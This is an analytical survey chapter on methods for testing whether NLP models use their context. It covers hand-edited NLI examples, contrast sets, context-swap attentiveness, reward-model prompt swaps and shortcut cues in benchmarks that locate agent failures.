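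For δ-SNLI, the researchers edited the hypothesis, which is part of the context in that task, and kept the premise and the update. In one example, the premise is that an audience is listening to a concert in the dark, the hypothesis is that the concert is at night, and the update is that blackout curtains cover the windows. The update is a weakener because the curtains offer another explanation for the darkness. If the hypothesis says "during the day" instead, the same update is a strengthener. Reversing a hypothesis reliably flips the label because anything that makes a statement more likely makes its opposite less likely.

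### Choosing and checking 600 edits

Srikanth and Rudinger needed targets that contain artifacts, so they picked test examples labelled correctly by the partial-input RoBERTa, by a full-input bag-of-words classifier that counts sequences of up to four words, or by both.

This rule also selects examples without artifacts, because a partial-input model gets some answers right by guessing. Suppose it uses artifacts to answer some δ-SNLI examples correctly and guesses on the rest. To reach 65% accuracy, it would have to answer 30% from artifacts and guess correctly on half of the other 70%. More than half of its correct answers (35 out of 65) would then be lucky guesses. The same calculation for SNLI gives about one in five. Selecting only examples on which the partial-input model is very confident would make the test more precise.

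The SNLI part has 50 edits for each of the six possible changes of label, and the δ-SNLI part has 150 in each direction. One author wrote all the edits. The other then labelled them without seeing the original label or the intended one. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa between the two authors was 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for δ-SNLI. With balanced labels, chance agreement is about 1/3 and 1/2, so they must have agreed on roughly 85% and 88% of the examples. That leaves about 44 disputed labels in SNLI and 36 in δ-SNLI. The paper doesn't mention correcting or removing any of them, so even a very good model could fall well short of 100%.

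### What the models got right

| Original label | New label | Edits | Full-input accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | neutral | 50 | 0.76 |
| entailment | contradiction | 50 | 0.76 |
| neutral | entailment | 50 | 0.42 |
| neutral | contradiction | 50 | 0.78 |
| contradiction | entailment | 50 | 0.90 |
| contradiction | neutral | 50 | 0.78 |
| weakener | strengthener | 150 | 0.76 |
| strengthener | weakener | 150 | 0.75 |

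A full-input model that only copied the partial-input model's answers would get every edited example wrong if the partial-input model had labelled the original correctly. RoBERTa's average accuracy was about 0.73 on SNLI and 0.75 on δ-SNLI, which is strong evidence that it uses the context, often even when an artifact favours the wrong answer.

The edits might have introduced new giveaways, such as words that tend to go with the new label. Srikanth and Rudinger did not train any model on the edited examples, so no model could learn the editor's habits. They also ran the full-input bag-of-words classifier on the edited set, and it scored 16% on SNLI and 24.3% on δ-SNLI. Both scores are below chance, partly because this classifier helped to select the examples. The scores show that individual words still point mostly to the old labels. But a bag-of-words classifier can't match words across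 two sentences, so RoBERTa might still get some edits right by using word overlap between the new premise and the hypothesis.

### Confidence before and after the edit

For δ-SNLI, Srikanth and Rudinger also plotted the full-input model's confidence in the original label before the edit against its confidence in that label after the edit made it wrong. A model that ignored the edited hypothesis would give the same probability both times, so all its points would lie on the diagonal. Most of the points lie below it, meaning that confidence in the original label usually fell.

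The horizontal axis shows the model's confidence in the old label before the edit, so points where the model is right both before and after the edit should fall in the bottom right. The paper says "bottom-left quadrant", which seems to be a mistake, since a point there would mean that the model was wrong before the edit. In a small cluster of points, the model was confident in the old label before the edit and remained so afterwards.

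Srikanth and Rudinger attribute this cluster to strong artifacts that are more complex than single words and override the context. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Some of these examples may be among the 36 or so whose labels the two authors disputed, and others may be hard. Strong artifacts should make the partial-input model unusually confident, so comparing its confidence on these examples with its confidence on the rest would help test the explanation.

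### How much of the title the results support

Srikanth and Rudinger write that the models are "consistently achieving above 70% accuracy" on edited examples. This is true of seven of the eight rows in their table. The exception is RoBERTa on examples whose label changes from neutral to entailment, which it gets wrong more often than right. In an appendix, they acknowledge that this category was difficult and show that much of the probability stayed on neutral, the old label. With only 50 examples, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, but the upper end of that range is 56%, still below 70%.

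The same model scored 0.91 on ordinary SNLI test examples, so accuracy fell by about 18 points. The drop on δ-SNLI was smaller, from 0.82 to about 0.75. Accuracy on the 600 originals would be a better baseline, but the paper doesn't give it. It was probably higher than on the whole test set, since the selection favoured examples that simpler models could solve.

Disputed labels can't explain all the errors. RoBERTa got about 80 of the 300 edited SNLI examples wrong. Even if these included all of the roughly 44 examples whose labels the authors disagreed on, about 36 clear failures would remain. The scores are also the best of five training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. If results are normally distributed across runs, the best of five averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

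The experiment covers one small model and two closely related datasets. Elazar and colleagues later tested more models and tasks and concluded that some full-input models do rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data.

The paper's title says that NLI models don't ignore context, which is too strong. In the discussion, Srikanth and Rudinger write more carefully that the models overcome artifacts "in many, but not all, cases". They claim only that the models meet a necessary condition for inference, and they call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which raise the possibility that a model neglects context but don't prove it. The experiment supports these more modest conclusions well.

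### Counterfactually augmented data and contrast sets

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had already edited SNLI premises in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They paid online workers to write two new premises for each hypothesis, one for each label that the original pair did not have. Three other workers checked each new pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements and discarded about 9% of the data.

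BERT trained on all of SNLI scored 90.4% on the original pairs but only 54.3% on those with new premises. A hypothesis-only network fell from 69.0% to 15.4%. Each hypothesis appears in the revised set with two different labels, so no model that ignores the premise can score above 50%. BERT does far better than the hypothesis-only network but only just exceeds this limit, so it evidently uses the premise, though not reliably.

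BERT's 54.3% is also well below the 73% that RoBERTa scored on Srikanth and Rudinger's edits, even though Kaushik and colleagues did not look for examples with artifacts. RoBERTa is the stronger model, and the workers' edits may have been harder or less accurately labelled. Either way, treating 73% as typical of models trained on SNLI would be a mistake.

One of the workers' edits suggests why going from neutral to entailment is hard. The hypothesis is "A tall person on a bike", and the premise describes an exhausted woman cycling in a competition. The worker made it a competition for people above seven feet. The model has to disregard "tall", a strong cue for neutral, and also infer the cyclist's height from the entry rules. An editor who wants entailment has to make the premise state or imply whatever detail the hypothesis added.

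Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on the edits, hence the name "counterfactually augmented data". BERT trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, scored 64.6% on the new premises, compared with 44.6% after training on the same number of unedited pairs. On the original pairs, the model trained mostly on edits was about four points less accurate than the one trained on unedited pairs.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommended that dataset makers edit some of their test examples in small ways that usually change the right answer. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and they wrote such sets for ten datasets. Their main measure is consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right, including the original. On DROP, which asks questions about numbers in a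 passage, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and its consistency was 39.0%.

Harder questions could also have caused such drops. To check, Gardner and colleagues answered examples from four of the datasets themselves, and nobody was given examples they had written. Their scores were only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals.

Consistency is particularly useful for testing whether a model uses its context. If two examples have the same target but different labels, a model that ignores the context can't get both right, so its consistency is zero. This is true for any dataset, and the test doesn't require training a partial-input model. Srikanth and Rudinger report accuracy only on the edited versions, so their results give only a possible range for consistency. If RoBERTa had labelled 91% of the SNLI originals correctly, its consistency would have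 been between 64% and 73%.

Gardner and colleagues caution that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A model that fails them has not learned the right rule, but passing them doesn't prove that it has, because a few edits never cover every relevant change. This caution applies to claims about reasoning. A consistency above zero is enough to support the weaker claim that a model uses the context at all.

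### Using language models to write and check the edits

Editing by hand is expensive. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, or $1.10 for a pair with three checks. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) used GPT-4o to invent false answers to questions, write reference texts supporting them, and validate the results in a fresh chat. It reports a total cost of $77.83 for 29,000 validated examples, about a quarter of a cent each.

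Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, applied the idea to SNLI. He looked for hypotheses containing word pairs that strongly predict a label, such as "nobody is", and had GPT-5-mini make small changes to the premises so that another label became correct. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged the edits, and he kept only those approved unanimously. He also checked the validation examples by hand. The model ELECTRA-Small scored 89.4% on ordinary SNLI examples and had a consistency of 63.5% on 468 pairs of originals and edits. Further training on a mix of similar pairs and ordinary examples raised its consistency to 81.0%.

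A model's approval is a weaker check than people's. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 human participants on edits to SNLI, news articles and film reviews. The most reliable judges came from a different model family than the editor and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. Judges fine-tuned on the dataset were often among the worst, even though they were the most accurate on ordinary examples. Even the best judge's estimate of how many edits had changed the label differed from the participants' by 22.78 points on average.

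On SNLI, the participants judged that every sampled edit had changed the label, while the language-model judges gave shares 14 to 62 percentage points lower. The participants may have been too generous, since their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.55 across the three datasets). The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are probably better. But if judges are too strict, they reject valid edits, and the edits that remain will tend to be ones that language models find easy.

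In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), GPT-4o writes the edits and a different model, Qwen3-32B, judges them. If Qwen3-32B rejects an edit, GPT-4o receives the reasons and tries again. These edits remove a suspected cue and keep the label, but the same procedure would work for edits that change the label.

The model being tested should have no part in this loop. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) have a language model revise a text repeatedly until a classifier changes its prediction. The revised texts can help explain the prediction, but they don't make a fair test set, because they are selected for changing the classifier's answer, whether or not the right answer has changed. In all 21 combinations of editor and feedback, edits to SNLI premises, which serve as the context, changed BERT's prediction less often than edits to hypotheses. With Qwen3-32B and written feedback, for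 example, the rates were 60% for premises and 75% for hypotheses. BERT may give the premise too little weight, or premises may just be harder to edit.

For question answering, an edit can be as simple as replacing one name with another. *COFFEQA* (2026) prompts a model to replace the original answer throughout the passage and leave everything else unchanged. This shows whether the tested model takes its answer from the passage, but not whether it can draw an inference from it. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) generates several rewrites and chooses the one that conflicts most with what a model appears to have memorised. Models scored lower on these passages than on ones rewritten around a random alternative answer, so the size of the drop in score depends on how the edits are chosen as well as on the model.

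### Designing a new set of edits

Fifty edits per label change are enough to reveal a large failure, but not to compare label changes whose results differ by 10 percentage points. In the worst case, a margin of error of 10 points requires about 100 edits per label change, and a margin of 5 points requires about 385. SNLI has six possible label changes, so the total would be about 600 or 2,300 edits. Most of Gardner and colleagues' edits took one to three minutes each, so writing 600 would take about 10 to 30 hours, and writing 2,300 would take about 40 to 115 hours.

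At least two people who did not write the edits should label them without seeing the original label, the intended label or any model's answer. They should also label the originals, mixed in with the edits, to show whether editing made the examples harder or more ambiguous. Researchers should report accuracy separately for the examples on which all the labellers agree. If a language model does most of the labelling, people should check a random sample from each category, including edits that the model rejected.

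A test needs the same number of edits for each change of label, and a separate result for each. Srikanth and Rudinger's average on SNLI could have been anywhere from 42% to 90% with a different mix of label changes. Román Jaimes's set has no edits that make neutral the correct label, so it can't test whether a model switches to neutral when the premise no longer settles the question. Some edits that change the wording of the context but not the right answer are also useful. If a model fails on these as often as on the others, the cause is more likely to be unfamiliar wording than failure to use the context.

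## Swapping in the context of another example

Elazar and colleagues developed the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, which replaces an example's context with one from another example chosen at random and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The test needs only a labelled dataset and the model's predictions, so they could run it on ten datasets covering four tasks without editing contexts by hand.

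### How the test works

When the two parts of an input have nothing to do with each other, the correct label is usually predictable. For example, a passage about the immune system doesn't answer a question about a film. This chapter calls the label for unrelated parts the default label, and it depends on the task:

| Task | Datasets | Default label |
|---|---|---|
| NLI with three labels | MNLI, WANLI | neutral |
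| NLI with two labels | RTE | non-entailment |
| Deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases | QQP, PAWS | not a paraphrase |
| Answering questions about a passage | SQuAD 2.0, DuoRC, NewsQA | no answer |
| Answering questions about an image | VQA 2.0 | no answer |
| Judging a statement about two images | NLVR2 | false |

The tester runs the model on held-out examples and drops those for which it predicts the default label, since that prediction should stay the same after a swap. For each remaining example, the tester keeps the target and replaces the context with one from another example, drawn at random from the same split, doing this five times. Attentiveness is the share of these swaps that change the prediction.

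Suppose a model predicts entailment for the premise "The other men shuffled" and the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around". One of the five random premises might be "The dog barked", which makes neutral the correct label. If the model switches to neutral for four of the five but still predicts entailment for the other, its attentiveness on this example is 80%.

A model that ignores the context gives the same prediction for every premise, so its attentiveness is zero. This makes the score easier to interpret than accuracy, which can be high without the context. With three labels, though, a model can respond to the new premise and still be wrong, for example by switching from entailment to contradiction when the correct label is neutral.

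Each model is tested on its own non-default predictions, so the examples differ somewhat between models. Elazar and colleagues also compared the NLI models on examples where all the models originally made the same prediction. The MNLI scores fell by about four points, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

To check the default labels, they read 50 swapped examples from each dataset and judged whether the model's original prediction was now wrong. The prediction was wrong in all 50 for six datasets and in 92% to 98% for the other four. VQA 2.0 had the lowest figure because the answer to a yes-or-no question is often still "no" when the image is replaced with a random one. Fifty examples give only a rough check, because even if the default label is right for all of them, it could be wrong for up to about 6% of swapped examples overall.

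### A strong partial-input baseline does not predict neglect

Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned 12 text models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six families, for ten epochs per dataset. For NLI and paraphrase detection, they also trained partial-input models on one of the two sentences. The results, in percent, leave out full-input models that did no better than guessing:

| Dataset | Always guessing the most common label | Best partial-input model | Attentiveness of full-input models |
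|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 52.7 | 63.2 | 97.0–100 |
| WANLI | 48.3 | 55.7 | 97.8–99.8 |
| MNLI | 35.4 | 61.7 | 46.9–81.8 |
| QQP | 63.2 | 78.8 | 97.1–99.9 |
| PAWS | 55.8 | 58.6 | 78.7–100 |

On MNLI, a large NLI dataset with premises from many kinds of text, partial-input accuracy is high and attentiveness is low. The lowest attentiveness, 46.9%, comes from a model that had barely learned the task (its ordinary accuracy was 60.9%). But BERT-large was 86.3% accurate and still changed only 64.3% of its predictions when the context was swapped.

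QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, is an exception. A model that sees only one question scores almost 16 points above guessing in accuracy, yet every full-input model changed at least 97% of its "paraphrase" predictions when the other question was swapped. Full-input models may therefore still use the context even when a partial-input model finds a strong cue in the dataset.

Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion mainly from questions about passages. On SQuAD 2.0, attentiveness was between 97.6% and 99.5%. Their best "question-only" model scored 98.5%, but it did receive a passage. Following an earlier study, they inserted the correct answer at a random point in a random passage from elsewhere in the dataset. The score would be extraordinary without any passage, but a phrase inserted into unrelated text can be conspicuous, and it is often clear from the question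 whether to look for a name or a date.

The 98.5% therefore can't be compared with ordinary accuracy. The same network, DeBERTa-large, scored 89.6% with the real passages, so finding the planted answer was evidently easier. The gap was larger on NewsQA, at 96.8% against 66.0%. These baselines show that a model can spot an out-of-place answer, but they don't measure how often it could answer from the question alone. QQP is better evidence that partial-input accuracy doesn't always predict attentiveness.

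For VQA 2.0, the researchers swapped the image and the question separately. Two image-and-text models changed 64% to 65% of their predictions when given a different image, and 89% to 90% when given a different question. The paper describes this as greater attentiveness to images, but by its own definition the models were more attentive to questions. Some of the gap comes from the default label, which failed for 4 of the 25 image swaps the researchers checked and none of the 25 question swaps.

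### What an unchanged prediction means

If a prediction stays the same after a swap, the model may have relied on the target alone, or it may have used the new context and misclassified an unfamiliar combination. In MNLI, people wrote the neutral hypotheses with a particular premise in mind, so the two sentences usually share a topic. Training on such pairs gives a model little evidence that a premise about the Balkans and a hypothesis about an executive's plan should be labeled neutral. The model could easily treat the difference in topic as a contradiction, as BERT may have done on SNLI with the marching people and the trombonist.

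Swapping is safer than blanking the context because both texts are still ordinary sentences, but the pairing can be unlike anything in training. In PAWS, for example, the pairs come largely from scrambling the words of a sentence, so even the non-paraphrases share most of their words. RoBERTa-large predicted "paraphrase" for 21% of the random swaps. One sentence alone is almost useless for predicting the label, so the model is unlikely to have been using a shortcut based on one sentence. More probably, it had learned to detect subtle differences between similar sentences and had never been trained to reject a pair with nothing in common.

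Unfamiliar pairs are not always a problem, since models trained on WANLI, which also has three labels, changed nearly all their predictions. For MNLI, the partial-input model could help separate the two explanations. If the full-input model relies on the hypothesis, its unchanged predictions should be concentrated where the partial-input model is very confident in the same label. If the full-input model confuses a change of topic with contradiction, its unchanged predictions should mostly be contradictions, including many where the hypothesis reveals little about the label. Elazar and colleagues report one score per model and dataset, which is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

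In the five model families where both sizes learned MNLI, the larger model was one to four points more accurate but four to ten points less attentive.

### GPT-3 and the effect of demonstrations

Elazar and colleagues also tested models that they prompted instead of fine-tuning. The best known was a version of GPT-3 from 2022, which is now of historical interest. They gave it instructions and between zero and nine solved examples, known as demonstrations, with equal numbers for each label. On MNLI, its accuracy rose while its attentiveness fell:

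| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 66.0% |
| 6 | 76.3% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 77.4% | 62.0% |

Most of the change came with the first three demonstrations. On RTE and PAWS, attentiveness stayed above 99% throughout.

One suggestion in the paper is that GPT-3 had memorised the test examples, which would help on the originals but not on random pairs. This could explain low attentiveness, but not why attentiveness was 92.9% without demonstrations, when GPT-3 would have memorised the same examples. A bias towards neutral may explain more. If a model predicts neutral too often, the test includes only the examples it finds most clearly to be entailments or contradictions, and its predictions tend to return to neutral after a swap, so its accuracy is low but its attentiveness is high. Demonstrations that correct the bias would then raise accuracy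 and lower attentiveness, even if the model used the premise as much as before. The published figures don't include how often GPT-3 predicted each label, so this remains a guess.

Flan-T5, a family of models trained on 1,836 tasks with written instructions, allows a cleaner comparison because the same network can be tested both by prompting and after fine-tuning. When prompted without demonstrations, Flan-T5-large had an accuracy of 86.8% and an attentiveness of 94.8% on MNLI. After fine-tuning on MNLI, its accuracy rose to 90.4% but its attentiveness fell to 77.1%. The model was already accurate before fine-tuning, so a strong bias towards neutral can't explain its high attentiveness. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it either to rely more on the hypothesis or to treat unrelated sentences as contradictory.

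### Why Srikanth and Rudinger reached a different conclusion

Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that full-input models use their context, while Elazar and colleagues concluded that whether models do so depends on the data and the model. The studies have no dataset in common, so they do not directly contradict each other.

Both studies tested RoBERTa-base, and its scores were very similar. It changed 73.4% of its predictions on MNLI when the premise was swapped, and it labelled about 73% of the hand-edited SNLI examples correctly. It scored 76% and 78% on the edits most like a swap, which make neutral the correct label. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare these scores with. One group judged them high compared with the near-zero score of a model that copies the answers suggested by the target, while the other judged them low compared with the nearly 100% that models reached on RTE.

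The tests also differ in difficulty. An edited example counts as correct only if the model finds the new label, whereas a swap only requires the prediction to change. The edited premise also usually stays on the same topic as the hypothesis, while a swapped premise is usually about something else. But Srikanth and Rudinger chose examples likely to contain artifacts, while the swap test includes every non-default prediction. They also trained for two epochs instead of ten. These differences could push the scores in either direction, so their close match is partly a coincidence.

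Neither method transfers directly to the other's data. Defeasible inference has no default label, because an unrelated update, such as one about a menu, neither strengthens nor weakens the hypothesis. SNLI does have a default label, neutral, but it was correct for only 70% of the 50 swapped examples that Elazar and colleagues checked, so they left the dataset out. SNLI's captions often mention the same kinds of people, and its annotators assumed where possible that both sentences described the same person. A caption about a man pointing at a chalkboard therefore contradicts a hypothesis about a person walking over rough ground with a big bag.

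Suppose the other 30% of the swaps were all contradictions and half of the tested examples were contradictions to begin with. A model that labelled every pair correctly would then leave about 15% of its predictions unchanged and score 85%. Anyone who took 100% as the ideal would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the context in those cases.

### What high attentiveness leaves open

A high score shows that a model responds to unrelated contexts, which takes little understanding. As Elazar and colleagues point out, a model that predicts entailment whenever two sentences share enough words would score almost perfectly, because randomly paired sentences share few words. The same model would wrongly accept "The dog chased the man" as evidence that the man chased the dog.

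Dropping the default predictions also excludes about a third of an accurate model's predictions on a balanced dataset with three labels. A model could label every hypothesis that contains an unmentioned detail as neutral, without using the premise, and the test would not cover those predictions. Swapping in a random premise would not help, because neutral would still be correct. Testing these predictions requires writing or finding a premise that supports or rules out the detail.

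A model that always predicts the default label has no attentiveness score, and one that almost always predicts it may get a high score from only a few examples. Attentiveness is therefore informative only when reported with accuracy and the number of predictions tested. The paper's standard deviations, mostly under one percentage point for fine-tuned models, come from the choice of random contexts, not from differences between training runs.

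### Training on swapped pairs

The swapped examples can also serve as training data. For every training example with a non-default label, Elazar and colleagues added a copy with a random context and the default label. This enlarges a balanced three-label dataset by two thirds. On MNLI, adding these copies raised T5-large's attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7%, while accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

The added copies raise the loss of a model that ignores the premise, even when the hypothesis contains a strong cue. If every hypothesis containing "nobody" was originally labelled a contradiction, half of the examples with these hypotheses are now labelled neutral, so a model that ignores the premise has a loss of one bit on every example with such a hypothesis.

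The model can recover that bit, however, just by detecting whether the two sentences belong together. It could check for a shared topic, answer neutral if there is none, and otherwise rely on "nobody" as before. It would then pass the swap test, whose pairs are made the same way as the added training data, but still fail when someone edits the premise to make the hypothesis containing "nobody" true. The added copies also don't address cues for neutral, since neutral examples have no swapped copies.

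The unchanged accuracy fits this explanation but does not prove it. A model that had learned to reason from every premise might also show no gain on ordinary MNLI examples, where the artifacts still predict the right labels. Testing on premises hand-edited to change the label while staying on topic would distinguish the two cases. Without such a test, the result is good evidence that T5-large learned to detect mismatches, but very little evidence that it learned to reason from the premise.

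The same repair worked less well for GPT-3. Adding swapped pairs to its nine demonstrations raised attentiveness from 66.2% to 76.7% but lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 66.4%. (The starting figure was 62.0% in the main experiment, for what seems to be the same setting.) A control prompt with extra neutral demonstrations but no swapped pairs gave 69.3% attentiveness and 78.1% accuracy. The swapped pairs therefore had an effect beyond that of adding neutral examples.

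### Swapping the prompts of reward models

A reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose training data. Here the prompt is the context and the response is the target. A reward model that ignored the prompt would favour well-written responses even when they answered the wrong question.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise*, a study of how well reward models select data. They scored each response under its own prompt and under four random prompts from other examples. There is no default label, so they measured how far the score fell, in standard deviations of the original scores. They also measured match accuracy, their term for how often a response scored higher under its own prompt than under all four others, which would be 20% by chance.

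Random prompts are easy to reject, so they added harder ones. Some were the prompts most similar to the original in the dataset. Others came from a language model, which wrote three related tasks for each prompt and, for a smaller set, narrower questions. The table gives the range for six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters:

| Wrong prompts | Average fall in score | Match accuracy |
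|---|---|---|
| Four random prompts | 1.09–3.65 | 88–99% |
| Four most similar prompts | 1.16–3.31 | 88–98% |
| Three related tasks | 1.08–2.55 | 94–97% |
| Narrower questions | 0.70–1.29 | 69–79% |

Rewording the original prompt changed the scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, so the reward models respond much more to what the prompt asks than to its wording. The lower accuracy on narrower questions is hard to interpret because a response that answers the whole question often answers the narrower one too.

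A control replaced every response with the same polite sentence. If the original prompts still produced the highest confidence more often than chance, the cause would have to be the prompts themselves rather than their fit with the responses. Against random prompts, the originals produced the highest confidence 19% to 21% of the time, as expected, because both came from the same pool. The control is more informative for the related tasks, where chance is 25%. Two models were still most confident with the original prompt 43% and 47% of the time, so part of their apparent sensitivity to the task was unrelated to the response.

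A small formatting error can ruin the test. A conversation given to a reward model should end with a marker. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed it, the fall in score for one model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, shrank from 3.16 standard deviations to 0.51. A tester who left out the marker by accident could easily conclude that the model does not use its prompts.

The same Skywork model had a match accuracy of 99% with random prompts, but it did much worse when the differences were subtle. *RMGAP* (2026) starts with four responses in different styles and has a language model write a prompt to suit each. For example, one prompt about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Skywork's average score on this benchmark was 69.97. The two scores measure different things, but they suggest a model can reliably recognise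 an unrelated prompt and still often miss what a prompt specifically asks for.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) deleted the question from reasoning problems instead of swapping it, and found that scores generally changed less than when parts of the solution were missing. It concludes that the question matters less than the reasoning steps. But a solution often restates the facts it needs, and a wrong question can contradict those facts while a missing one cannot. If a reward model mainly checks whether the text is consistent, its score would change a lot after a swap and little after a deletion, so this result is compatible with the swap results.

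Greater sensitivity to wrong prompts does not make a reward model more useful either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had nine models each select the best 30% of a pool of responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The model whose scores fell most under wrong prompts chose responses that averaged 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best selection.

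## Moving a shortcut while the right answer stays the same

Edits and swaps change the context so that a model should change its answer. The reverse test keeps the correct answer fixed and changes only a pattern that the model may be using as a shortcut. A model that solves the task as intended should give the same answer. If its answer changes or its accuracy falls, the pattern was probably influencing it.

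A model can learn to use the answer's position in a text as a shortcut. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT only on SQuAD questions answered in the first sentence of the accompanying passage. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 85.8 on new questions of this kind and 12.1 on questions answered later in the passage. BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored about 88.6 on both groups, so the later questions weren't harder. But the comparison uses different questions for each position, and a tester may not have a second model to show that they are equally difficult.

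In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Tianyang Xu and Jing Gao avoid this problem by moving the pattern within a single example. They use the word "cue" for any part of the input that predicts the label on its own, whether or not a model uses it.

### Finding the step that made an agent fail

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. When a run fails, developers want to know which step caused the failure. A judge, usually another language model, reads the log and names a step. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the right answer as the earliest step at which a corrected action would have made the run succeed.

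Judging a step usually means comparing it with others. In one run, an agent looking for a book writes at step 8 that "the book has been accounted for", although it noted at step 7 that the drawer was empty. Step 8 looks reasonable on its own. The target here is therefore a single step, and the context is the rest of the run.

Labelling natural failures takes a lot of work. *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, avoids this work by causing the failures. Its pipeline replays a successful run up to some step, adds to the agent's prompt an instruction that causes an error at that step, and lets the agent continue.

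Xu and Gao studied the 311 runs of one agent in the benchmark, ALFAgent, which plays a text game about household tasks. Each run has 30 steps and one injected error. In 310 runs, the log contains the agent's reasoning as well as its actions up to and including the faulty step, and the reasoning fields are empty after that. The remaining run has no reasoning. A rule that picks the last step with reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time without using any of the words in the log.

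The wording of the reasoning is a second cue. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier to score each step using only the words and pairs of words in it, and picked the step with the highest score. On tasks it had not trained on, the classifier found the error in all 311 runs. Without the reasoning text, it found only 21.2% of the errors. Words such as "already", "keeps" and "now" raised a step's score the most.

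Some of this success may be legitimate. In one run, the faulty step includes the claim that a CD can replace a cellphone, and a careful reader could object to that without seeing the rest of the log. But the classifier also picks out the claim about the book, which nobody could check from that step alone. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests don't show how much the classifier relies on plainly stated mistakes and how much it relies on traces of the injection.

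Another experiment suggests that much of the signal is specific to particular agents. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a locator that also scores steps one at a time, mainly from the words in each step. It found 90.9% of the faulty steps across all eight text-based agents in the benchmark, and 86.8% with the content words masked and the task description removed. When they left ALFAgent out of the training data, it found only 27.0% of ALFAgent's errors. A general sign of a mistake should have carried over better, although the agents' logs also differ in style and format. The locator did about as poorly (27.1%) on TraceElephant, a set of natural failures, but that set has only 218 runs, and they are several times longer.

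Such flaws are easy to introduce by accident. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for finding unnecessary permissions in agents' settings. In one of its six sources, the permission that the agent needed always came first, so a rule that used only the order found all 510 unnecessary ones without a false alarm. The researchers now require that no simple detector of the injection itself can find injected errors. One of their own two sets failed this requirement.

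### Adding reasoning after the error

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, as judges that name the faulty step in ALFAgent runs, using two random seeds for each model. They split the runs into five parts so that no judge was tested on a task it had trained on. All four judges scored between 99.7% and 100%, about 41 percentage points above GPT-4.1, which was prompted but not fine-tuned. These scores alone don't show whether the judges compare steps or notice where the reasoning stops.

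To separate the two, Xu and Gao had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fill every empty reasoning field after the error with a sentence giving a purpose for that step's action. They did not tell DeepSeek which step was faulty. They left the original text unchanged, so the correct answer stayed the same, but the reasoning now ran to step 30. The researchers read 72 of the 6,540 added sentences, and 71 met their criteria.

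| Judge | Original accuracy | With added reasoning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned, first seed | 100.0% | 2.3% | −97.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned, second seed | 99.7% | 0.6% | −99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, first seed | 99.7% | 64.0% | −35.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, second seed | 99.7% | 68.8% | −30.9 |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% | −4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% | −4.2 |
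| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% | −9.0 |
| One-step classifier | 100.0% | 91.0% | −9.0 |

(The changes come from exact counts, so some differ by 0.1 from the rounded accuracies.)

The last four rows show how much harder the added text could have made the task for any judge. The judges that were not fine-tuned lost at most 9.0 points, as did the one-step classifier, which can't tell where the reasoning stops and was misled only by the words of the new sentences. The text itself therefore seems to explain at most about 9 of the points that the fine-tuned judges lost. A judge that starts near 55% has fewer points to lose, but the fine-tuned judges also lost a larger share of their original accuracy, at least 31% each, compared with 16% for Claude Sonnet 5.

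Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B still did better than GPT-4.1 after the change, so it must have learned something besides where the reasoning stops, perhaps the same wording that the one-step classifier uses.

A further control makes it less likely that the fine-tuned judges lost accuracy only because the input was unlike their training data, as could also happen with a blanked context. Xu and Gao added one generic sentence, saying that the trajectory continues, to the empty fields after the error. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 29.6 points with one seed and 59.2 with the other. Xu and Gao then tested the second-seed models with the same sentence added to every step before the error, where it doesn't change the point at which the reasoning stops. Neither model lost any accuracy. The sentence was just as unfamiliar in both places, so its position must have caused the losses.

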